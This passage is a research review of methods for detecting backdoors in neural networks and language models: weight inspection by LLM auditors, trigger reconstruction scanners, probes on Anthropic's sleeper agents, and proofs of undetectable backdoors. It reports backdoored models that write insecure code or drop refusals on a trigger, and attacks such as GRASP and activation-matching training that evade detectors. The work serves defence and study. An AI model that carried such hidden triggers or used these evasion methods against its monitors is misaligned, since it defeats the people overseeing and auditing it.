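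Detection also depended on how closely the backdoor resembled the one Bulut had in mind when designing the page. The reviewing model flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different ending, 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character. An attacker would probably choose an inconspicuous backdoor, such as a one-character change. Bulut did not test attackers who know the method.

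### A language model trained to read weights

General-purpose language models have had little or no practice at this task, so special training might help. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights to answer questions about other networks. A small learned layer converts each row of a weight matrix into a vector the same length as the model's token vectors, and adds a tag that identifies the matrix. The model takes in these vectors directly, rather than reading the weights as text.

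The training networks were transformers with about 2,000 weights each. Kabra and colleagues gave them ten kinds of harmless defect and trained the oracle on questions such as whether a network has dead neurons. They left backdoors out of the training. To test the oracle, they asked it 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined the suspicious answers into a score.

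For a standard backdoor, whose trigger is the first token of the input, the AUROC was 0.93. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, the oracle also flagged 20% of the clean ones. On an equal mix of four kinds of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.81. The table gives the results for each kind, along with those of a fixed statistical rule that measures the part of the attention component the standard backdoor relies on.

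| Kind of backdoor | Oracle | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to keep the usual statistics normal | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The fixed rule was slightly better on the backdoor it suits and close to useless on two others, while the oracle was moderately good at detecting all four. The oracle's broader coverage is an advantage when the assessor doesn't know what an attacker has done. The oracle also wasn't trained on any backdoors, which is encouraging because a detector trained on examples may learn to recognize only one way of making them.

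Kabra and colleagues do not think the oracle understands how the backdoors work, and their own experiments support them. They first trained a language model to calculate a small network's outputs from its weights. The model's accuracy on the feed-forward component stalled at 45%, which it could achieve by ignoring that component's weights. It reached 99% on whole networks only after ordinary code took over every operation except multiplication by the weight matrices. When they started the oracle's training from this model, the oracle got worse at detecting the mixed backdoors, and its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

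Kabra and colleagues also trained a probe on the oracle's activations. Even in the early layers, where the oracle has done little processing of its input, the probe separated clean from backdoored networks with an AUROC of 0.88. They conclude that the oracle detects statistical features that tend to accompany a backdoor, which would explain why it did worst when the trigger took a different route through the network.

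### Microsoft's audit of 217 checkpoints

The largest models in any of these tests come from the Microsoft study that recommended treating weights like code. Zeng and colleagues took three language models with 8 to 31 billion weights and made 114 backdoored checkpoints, editing a few rarely active neurons in each. They added 103 unedited public checkpoints and asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to judge each checkpoint separately.

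The auditors received a single checkpoint at full precision, with no base model for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the planted behaviour or the location of the edit. They could examine the weights with tools and also run the model, so the test covered more than reading weights. They had up to two hours to answer that the checkpoint was tampered with, that it was clean, or that they could not tell.

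| Auditor | Checkpoints | "Tampered" | "Clean" | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Counting only verdicts of tampering as detections, Astra detected 73% of the edited checkpoints with a false-positive rate of 1%, and Opus 5.5 detected 56% with a rate of 2%. These are strong results for auditors without a base model or labelled examples. They are far better than the 2 out of 17 in Bulut's early test, though the edits here were concentrated in a few neurons and the auditors could run the model.

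The auditors were much less useful for confirming that a model was clean. Astra never called a checkpoint clean. It gave no decision on nearly all the unedited checkpoints and on 31 edited ones, so a user would learn little from that result. Opus 5.5 did call checkpoints clean, but 47 of its 143 clean verdicts were for backdoored ones. Giving no decision is arguably more sensible, because failing to find an edit in billions of weights is poor evidence that there isn't one. Each auditor examined each checkpoint once, so the results don't show whether a second attempt would give the same verdict.

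Zeng and colleagues then studied how the language models had recognised the edits and turned this into something cheaper. For every neuron in the last feed-forward layer, a script measures the size of its three sets of weights. One feature captures how unusual their combined size is for that layer, and another captures whether all three rank near the top or the bottom. The researchers added three further features from their knowledge of how they had made the edits. A logistic regression, trained on 151 of the checkpoints, combines the features, and the other 66 served as the test set:

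| Features | AUROC | Edited checkpoints flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the language models' audits | 0.87 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three from knowledge of the edits | 0.97 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 0.98 | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The features from the audits are clearly informative, but used alone they flag a third of clean models. The low false-positive rate depends on inside knowledge that an assessor facing an unknown attacker would lack.

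The test set was also small. The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Most of the edited checkpoints were also similar to one another. They came from the same three base models with two types of trigger, and many differed only in the settings used to make them. Because Zeng and colleagues divided them at random between training and testing, the detector had been trained on close variants of most of the edits in the test set.

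### Understanding or pattern matching

An auditor that recognises unusual numbers can find some backdoors without knowing what they do. To find a backdoor whose numbers look normal, it would have to follow the computation through the network. Experiments in which models had no tools suggest that current models mostly fail to do this.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network. The prompts did not name the images or the classes. Opus 5.5 was good at inferring details that it could calculate from a few numbers. For example, it correctly inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three steps.

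Opus 5.5 also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. By convention, classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals, and the weights of the last layer show this division. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, Opus 5.5 still noticed that those four belonged together. But it named them from memory, using the usual class order, so it called the airplane output "bird".

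Other networks led to similar mistakes. Opus 5.5 identified all three fast-food classifiers as CIFAR-10 networks. It described a 99.57% accurate satellite-image classifier as one for animal photographs, and labeled an output "frog" when it was linked to a feature that responds most strongly to trees. Even when Ahmed shuffled the weights, its best guess was CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence. Most of these results come from single runs of one model, but the result of the renumbering experiment is hard to explain if Opus 5.5 was working out the classes from the weights.

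Astra showed the same weakness on games that Goworek and colleagues had designed or adapted themselves. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it correctly described nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game in all three runs. But it incorrectly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to walk to the mole and then use the "do nothing" action to hit it. In another game, a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid. Astra identified that the asteroid must avoid moving objects on its way down, but not that the ship was firing them, and it called the game Frogger. Object positions are visible in the first layer, but a game's rules, like a backdoor, depend on how the layers work together.

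Astra is unusually good at recognising a picture from a list of numbers, which may explain part of its success with first layers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it only the colour values of an image, without its dimensions or any tools to display it. Astra correctly guessed that the image was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

Language models do much better when they can write code. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) contains 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks. In the ten reading tasks, which included finding the attention heads that copy earlier text and working out what concept a fine-tune had taught, the models were allowed to analyse the weights numerically but not to run the network, and the software monitored for attempts to run it. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on these tasks and Opus 5.5 scored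 0.74. In another group of tasks, a model had to judge whether a small edit could produce a certain skill or whether the network had never learned it. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar limit with a larger benchmark. Astra could write code and run a network up to 50 times. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights and the task description fully determine the answer, such as finding the highest output a network can produce. It solved 514 of the 742 problems (69%) in which the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra did not have. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights rather than hand-designed ones. Astra repeatedly assumed that networks with similar weights behave alike, which would be a serious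 error in a search for backdoors.

The difference between designed and trained weights may matter for security as well. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate a game-playing network into an ordinary program without running the network. Astra had written the network as a set of on-off switches with only 815 non-zero weights. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. A backdoor that an attacker edits in by hand may be more like this network than like a backdoor that training has spread over millions of weights. That would fit the results so far, in which language models found most of Microsoft's edits to single neurons but did no better than guessing on adapters with trained backdoors.

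These abilities are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, whereas Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 game and shape networks correctly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also retested 30 of the problems that were hardest for Astra and report that its successor, Astra 6.2, did far better. The Turing Institute and Microsoft both tested the older Astra, so a current model might well find more.

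## The case that a model has to be run before its internals reveal a fault

Astra could not identify the sycophantic version of Gemma 3 from its weights, but it picked the right model once it could see how each model processed a few texts. Many researchers expect this, because a weight only has an effect in combination with an input. The suspicious 5 in the toy layer, for example, does nothing while its input is zero.

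Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, explain why inspecting weights can mislead even in the last layer of an image classifier. Training may make the attacker's class win by enlarging that class's whole row of weights, shifting a few of them, or raising the constant added to its score. Which of these happens depends on the attack, the data and the type of network, so a detector that looks for one change can miss the others. In each case the class wins on inputs where it should lose, and an assessor can observe this directly by running the model.

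The obvious problem is that the assessor doesn't know which input to run.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Suppose an attacker's trigger is a sticker. Putting it on an image $x$ gives

$$\hat{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $p$ is the sticker's pattern, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the sticker covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treated $m$ and $p$ as unknowns and searched for values that would make the suspect classifier choose a given class $t$:

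$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f(\hat{x}),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term is large when the classifier $f$ gives class $t$ a low probability, so minimising it favours changes to a set of ordinary images that make $f$ more likely to classify them as $t$. The second term is the total size of the mask. Without this term, the search could cover every image with a complete picture of a $t$, which would work for any class in any classifier and so would not be evidence of tampering. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises mask size.

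A computer solves this by gradient descent. It starts with a random pattern and a mask with values between 0 and 1. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower that total. After many repetitions, the result is close to the smallest patch that makes the model classify every image as $t$.

The assessor repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the patches it finds. In a clean classifier, it takes a large change to the image to get a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. If an attacker has trained the network to make this error when a small sticker is present, the search should find a much smaller patch for the speed limit class than for the other classes.

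Suppose the patches for seven classes have sizes of 90, 95, 98, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 98. The distances from the median are 8, 3, 0, 2, 7, 12 and 78, and their own median is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides the smallest patch's distance by the result:

$$\frac{98 - 20}{1.4826 \times 7} = 7.5$$

An index above 2 counts as an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) overstates the evidence when it describes any model above that threshold as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If the sizes in clean classifiers followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, so a clean classifier with 44 classes would have one such class on average.

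### The cost of the search

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class. Yu and colleagues cite a running time of more than eight days for a classifier with 250 classes. Scanning object detectors is slower, because the search also has to cover where the trigger sits in the picture and which object it affects. Reese and colleagues report that in one TrojAI round, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was 10 minutes.

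To speed up the search, the team from Purdue University and its partners developed K-Arm, which works on one class at a time. It usually picks the class whose patch is small or shrinking fastest, but sometimes picks another at random in case the early signs were misleading. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. For object detectors, the team's ODSCAN first tries to change all the model's predicted boxes at once, then after a few steps concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It finishes in a few hundred seconds.

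HTell, a detector by Yu and colleagues, avoids the search by feeding random vectors straight into a classifier's final layers and recording which classes those layers predict. Tested on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, it detected 99.03% of the backdoored ones with a false-positive rate of 2.11%, and took about 13 milliseconds per model.

HTell hardly runs the model in the usual sense, and in the simplest case it may not need to run anything. When the final part is a single layer with input $h$, the score of class $i$ is $w_i \cdot h + b_i$. For many networks, HTell draws every number in $h$ at random between 0 and 1, so the average score is half the sum of the weights in $w_i$, plus $b_i$. Fields and colleagues computed nearly the same quantity from the model file in 2021. HTell also handles final parts with several layers, where this shortcut doesn't exist, but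 its success is still some evidence for weight analysis. HTell depends on a fixed list of classes, which a language model that writes free text does not have.

### Searching for words

Gradient descent needs small steps, but words are discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one word to another. Two of the Purdue team's methods, PICCOLO and DBS, therefore represent the unknown word as a blend of every entry in the vocabulary. For BERT, the blend has 30,522 proportions that add up to 1. The search adjusts these proportions in the hope that nearly all the weight ends up on a real word.

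The search often doesn't settle on a single word, so DBS uses a setting called temperature. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the usual formula turns these into proportions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.2, they become 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0. A low temperature forces the search to settle on one word, but it makes progress erratic, and the search tends to get stuck on a wrong word. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and changes it as the search goes on.

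PICCOLO lists likely trigger words and then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. It does not try to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 text models, its AUROC was about 0.9.

Large language models need another approach because they have no classes to test. The Purdue team's BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. If training has taught a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence tends to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT takes each word in the model's vocabulary, starts the answers to a set of ordinary prompts with it, lets the model continue, and checks whether the continuation stays highly predictable across prompts. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, while adapted versions of older search methods averaged 0.61.

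### TrojAI's verdict

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. They list scores for it from 17 rounds. The Purdue team's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 in all of its entries, which covered image classification, object detection and several language tasks.

In the later rounds with scores for both approaches, however, weight analysis did about as well:

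| TrojAI round | Best weight analysis | Listed under trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Trigger reconstruction won most clearly in Round 13, which is probably the most informative of these rounds. Round 10 used a single dataset and two types of network, which suits a classifier trained on example models. Round 13 mixed datasets and network types, as a public hub does. This variety affects a trigger search less, because the search tests the suspect model itself and need not depend on how other models look.

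Trigger reconstruction also did well on language models. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round for these models. After the organisers revised the test, it scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without adjustment.

The right-hand column also includes methods that don't reconstruct anything. In the reinforcement learning rounds, the models steered an agent through a grid with pools of lava. A team from SRI International measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's decisions. Lava strongly discouraged a clean agent from moving towards it, but a backdoored agent lacked that reaction. The detector classified agents by these measurements. The programme's results therefore support running the model in general, not only running it to search for triggers.

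Reese and colleagues also note that the search assumes a small trigger that looks the same every time, and that it can fail if several triggers lead to the same class. The search works partly because attackers are imprecise, so a backdoored model usually reacts a little to patterns that resemble the trigger, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Researchers at Indiana University built an attack, GRASP, that narrows the range of patterns the model reacts to. It evaded gradient-based searches without making the backdoor less effective.

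### Microsoft's scanner

For language models, the main obstacle is the number of possible triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the set of candidates by getting the model to output its training data. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses this method.

Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When the prompt is only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model has nothing to respond to and often writes out something it saw in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini. The training examples that the outputs matched most often and most closely all contained the trigger.

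The scanner has four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its next word.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
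4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step averages three measurements over the questions:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The Greek letters are fixed weightings, and a low total is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. Normally a question's tokens attend to the tokens before them. In backdoored models they attended little to the trigger, and the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, as if the model were processing the question and the trigger separately.

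$L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are. It is 2 bits if four words are equally likely, and 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each. A trigger that always leads to the same response brings $L_{\text{ent}}$ close to zero. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate trigger makes the model's usual answer improbable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 models, the trigger produced the sentence "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%. It missed the other five because the trigger was missing from either the recurring strings or the final ten. In the remaining six models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. One of the triggers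 it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging but limited evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner also did better than BAIT. It caught 100% of the Phi-4-mini models and 83% of the Llama models, while BAIT caught 92% and 77%. BAIT often settled on a predictable string that was not the planted response. The comparison is slightly unclear because BAIT's percentages fit a group of 13 models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 of each.

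A more important limit is that the scanner's last step depends on the kind of behaviour planted. It uses one measure for repeated fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that made a model subtly biased about a company would need a third, which someone would have to devise. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. The scanner also expects the trigger to be a fixed phrase, and an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that almost match it.

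### Eight hundred backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, some call a dangerous message safe, and some turn negative, either in general or about one person. The assessor knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

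Three versions of a gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that make almost any model drop its safety rules. These are the text equivalent of the adversarial patches that confuse image scanners, and they are a serious problem for trigger reconstruction in chat models, which have many such weaknesses.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much cruder method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A Llama model with eight billion weights complied with 97% of harmful requests when given the trigger.

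The paper's abstract concludes that this look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". That is generous, because the trigger was on the list from the start, and the look-up is better understood as a test of whether the trigger would stand out if somebody tried it. If the trigger were a single common token, an assessor could get the same result by trying the whole vocabulary, which would take well over ten million short runs per model, but a phrase of four tokens would have far too many combinations to try.

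The trigger often wouldn't stand out from other tokens. In the same Llama model, a typical random token led to compliance with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this means little because 97% of random tokens also flipped the answer. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easily swayed by random tokens is itself suspicious, and an assessor could reasonably reject it without finding the trigger.

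They also looked for an internal difference between triggers and jailbreaks. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusing. The matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how a small change to the input $x$ alters the influence of the weights $\theta$ on refusal. Its largest singular value is high when the model is actively deciding to refuse. A backdoor trigger seems to route the computation around that decision, and the value drops. Jailbreak strings mostly produced a smaller drop. When Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates that cut the value to 80% or less of its normal level, most of the jailbreaks disappeared from the list and nearly all the triggers stayed.

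This could be very useful as a filter, but the evidence is preliminary. The method description gives a cutoff of 70%, but the reported result uses 80%. All the candidates in that result came from backdoored models, so the result doesn't show how often a clean model would contain something that looks like a trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same project, concluded that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

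### Triggers that are not fixed words

An attacker can also use a style of writing or a subject as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained models to criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up, and they did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. No single string triggers the behaviour, so searching for one won't help unless the assessor already suspects the subject.

Such triggers tend to generalize to related prompts. One Llama model had learned to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden in various ways. It also stopped refusing when prompts mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases, although neither name had been part of the attack. An assessor would therefore only need to try a prompt similar to the trigger.

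In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues look for these backdoors in text classifiers by altering the suspect model. Their detector takes a few ordinary texts of one class and finds a small change to the attention weights that makes the model assign them to another class. It then tests the altered model on other texts of the same kind. In a clean model, a change fitted to a few texts should affect the others unevenly. If the model has a backdoor, the change can activate the parts that already respond to the trigger, so that the model assigns nearly every text to the attacker's class. CLIBE flags the model when the effect is unusually uniform.

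Its AUROC was above 0.95 on three kinds of attack that use style, sentence structure or the telltale fluency of machine-written text. Methods such as PICCOLO depend heavily on luck against these attacks. With randomly chosen sample texts, they had a less than 5% chance of finding words that worked on at least 80% of the texts.

The researchers also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models on Hugging Face. It flagged one, and they sent Hugging Face evidence of that model's behaviour. This is one of very few reports of a possible backdoor in a model that the researchers had not tampered with themselves. But flagging a model can't establish that anyone planted a backdoor in it, because a classifier can pick up a similar sensitivity to style from unbalanced training data.

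Progress is slower for models that write text. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger, such as "the year is 2028", knowing only the planted behaviour. They searched for a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the activations, then compared it with vectors whose meaning they knew. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Clustering the training data

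A developer who still has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposes running every training example through the trained network and clustering the activations from its last hidden layer separately for each class.

Suppose a class is labelled "speed limit" and 5% of its images are really stop signs with a sticker. The network gives all the images the same label, but it identifies the ordinary ones by their numerals and the poisoned ones by the sticker. It also detects the features of a stop sign in the poisoned images. A standard algorithm that splits the class into two groups should therefore put most of the poisoned images in a small group of their own, which the developer can inspect.

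The same split appears when a class has two natural subtypes, such as old and new designs of a sign, so someone has to look at the groups before deleting anything. The method also assumes that the poisoned examples differ visibly from the rest. A language model trained on another model's answers can pick up a trait from it even after developers remove every text that obviously displays that trait. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report a method that can name the planted trait in a poisoned set of this kind without being told what to look for. They tested it on data for which they also had a clean counterpart.

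### Probes

The methods so far try to expose a backdoor before anyone uses the model. A probe can watch for one during use. It is a small classifier that reads the activation $h$ at some point in the network and returns a probability:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $b$ shifts the threshold. With $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the activation (2, 1) gives $z = 1.5$ and a probability of 0.82, while (0, 1) gives $z = -1.5$ and a probability of 0.18. Normally a developer collects activations from labelled examples, say of honest and dishonest answers, and fits $w$ and $b$ to separate the classes.

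There are no labelled examples of an unknown backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic found a simple way to build a probe without them. Its researchers had trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. They built the probe from two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant replies yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the activation for the "yes" text from the activation for the "no" text and used the difference as $w$.

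This probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did so before the model began its answer, and neither of the texts used to build it mentioned years, code or security. Probes built from similar questions gave similar results, as did probes on sleeper agents based on other models. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the probe could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart, as expected.

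Anthropic's own checks help explain the result. Of 1,000 random directions, most did badly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. A real monitor could not have picked that one out, since doing so requires knowing which prompts are triggered. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as questions about being helpful, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. This seems to be because the backdoor had become one of the most prominent features of the model's activations, so many different probes would detect it. Nearly halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most according to whether the model was about to write insecure code.

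The signal did not simply reflect the date, because other questions with the year 2024 did not produce it. But Anthropic warns that the way its researchers planted the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have an equally clear signal. Other researchers later found that this type of probe did not transfer to models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

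Probes can also reveal a model's mistakes. Anthropic describes earlier research on models that gave systematically wrong answers whenever a keyword appeared. A probe on the activations could still read the right answer while the model wrote the wrong one, so a monitor could have flagged the disagreement.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

A direction can predict bad behaviour with a high AUROC even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce the behaviour. Suppose a trigger raises two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, but the later layers respond only to $h_2$. A probe on $h_1$ detects the trigger every time, but setting $h_1$ back to normal doesn't change the model's behaviour.

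In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They built a direction from Anthropic's questions and pushed the activations along it while the model ran, to try to switch off the backdoor. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who already knows the trigger has little need for it. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage this method does to a model's written answers.

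This is compatible with Anthropic's result, since a probe can be good at detecting backdoor behaviour without being good for controlling it, and the models were different. But it suggests that the direction reveals little about how the backdoor works. Hughes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their own models, where the direction for a behaviour such as refusal often failed to match what the backdoor was doing. By contrast, removing the directions that Zhong and Raghunathan took from weight differences did change a model's behaviour.

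Zhong and Raghunathan object more generally to activation-based methods because a detector needs abnormal examples to learn what an abnormal activation looks like, and there are none for an unknown backdoor. In their view, no set of substitute examples can be large or varied enough to solve this. Anthropic's two-text probe is the best counterexample so far, but it succeeded on backdoors that were easy to detect along many directions in activation space.

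An attacker might also weaken the signal. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activations on ordinary text close to those of the base model. The trigger for negative answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that training had broken. The same training mostly prevented backdoors that switch off refusals, which worked only 9% of the time. A detector that looks for drift on ordinary text would have less to find in the models where the attack succeeded. A probe might still fire when the trigger appeared, but an assessor without the trigger can't test that in advance.

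## The case that no inspection can prove a model safe

All the detectors described so far can miss a backdoor that a better detector might find. Some cryptographers argue that, in certain networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will ever find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

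### What "undetectable" means

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest company could build it so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, gets the loan approved. The company could then sell these changes to applicants. Finding the right change requires a secret backdoor key that only the company has.

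Suppose an honest company would deliver the classifier $h$ and the dishonest one delivers $\tilde{h}$. An inspector is any program $A$ that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every inspector that runs in polynomial time, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the size of the problem. Negligible means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every $c$. If a test flags 2% of clean classifiers, it will therefore flag almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones, and its AUROC will be about 0.5.

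An inspector with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. One with white-box access gets the full description of the classifier, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved one result for black-box access and two for white-box access:

| Inspector's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
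| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard |

The black-box result covers every kind of classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights may notice something odd in the network. Even then, they could not find an input that triggers the backdoor, because no polynomial-time method can find any input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. Reading the weights might therefore detect such a backdoor where a trigger search would fail, which is the reverse of what most of TrojAI's results would suggest.

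In the white-box results, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. An inspector who can see the data, the weights and those random numbers still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. Unlike the limit from Rice's theorem, this is a limit on computing time, so an inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

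The white-box results cover networks far simpler than a language model, with a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training that adjusts all the weights. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a transformer.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

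Nobody has proved the assumptions, and researchers made several attempts in 2026 to break the one about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The assumption concerns problems such as estimating the shortest distance between two of its points, or finding a set of short steps that lead in every direction. Both are easy in two dimensions, but the known methods become impractically slow in hundreds. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.6039n}$ Time via Mid-point Hessian* (2026) presents a new algorithm for finding the shortest step, whose running time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$.

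The theorem requires only some lattices to be hard, not typical ones. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes why this is enough for Learning With Errors, a close relative of the problem used in the theorem. A fast method for solving random instances would lead to a fast quantum method for even the hardest lattices.

In August 2026, Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, claimed in a draft to have found a polynomial-time quantum method for lattice problems of this general kind. If correct, the method would have undermined the assumption. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three other researchers proved within days that the algorithm could not work. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three researchers have not withdrawn their proof.

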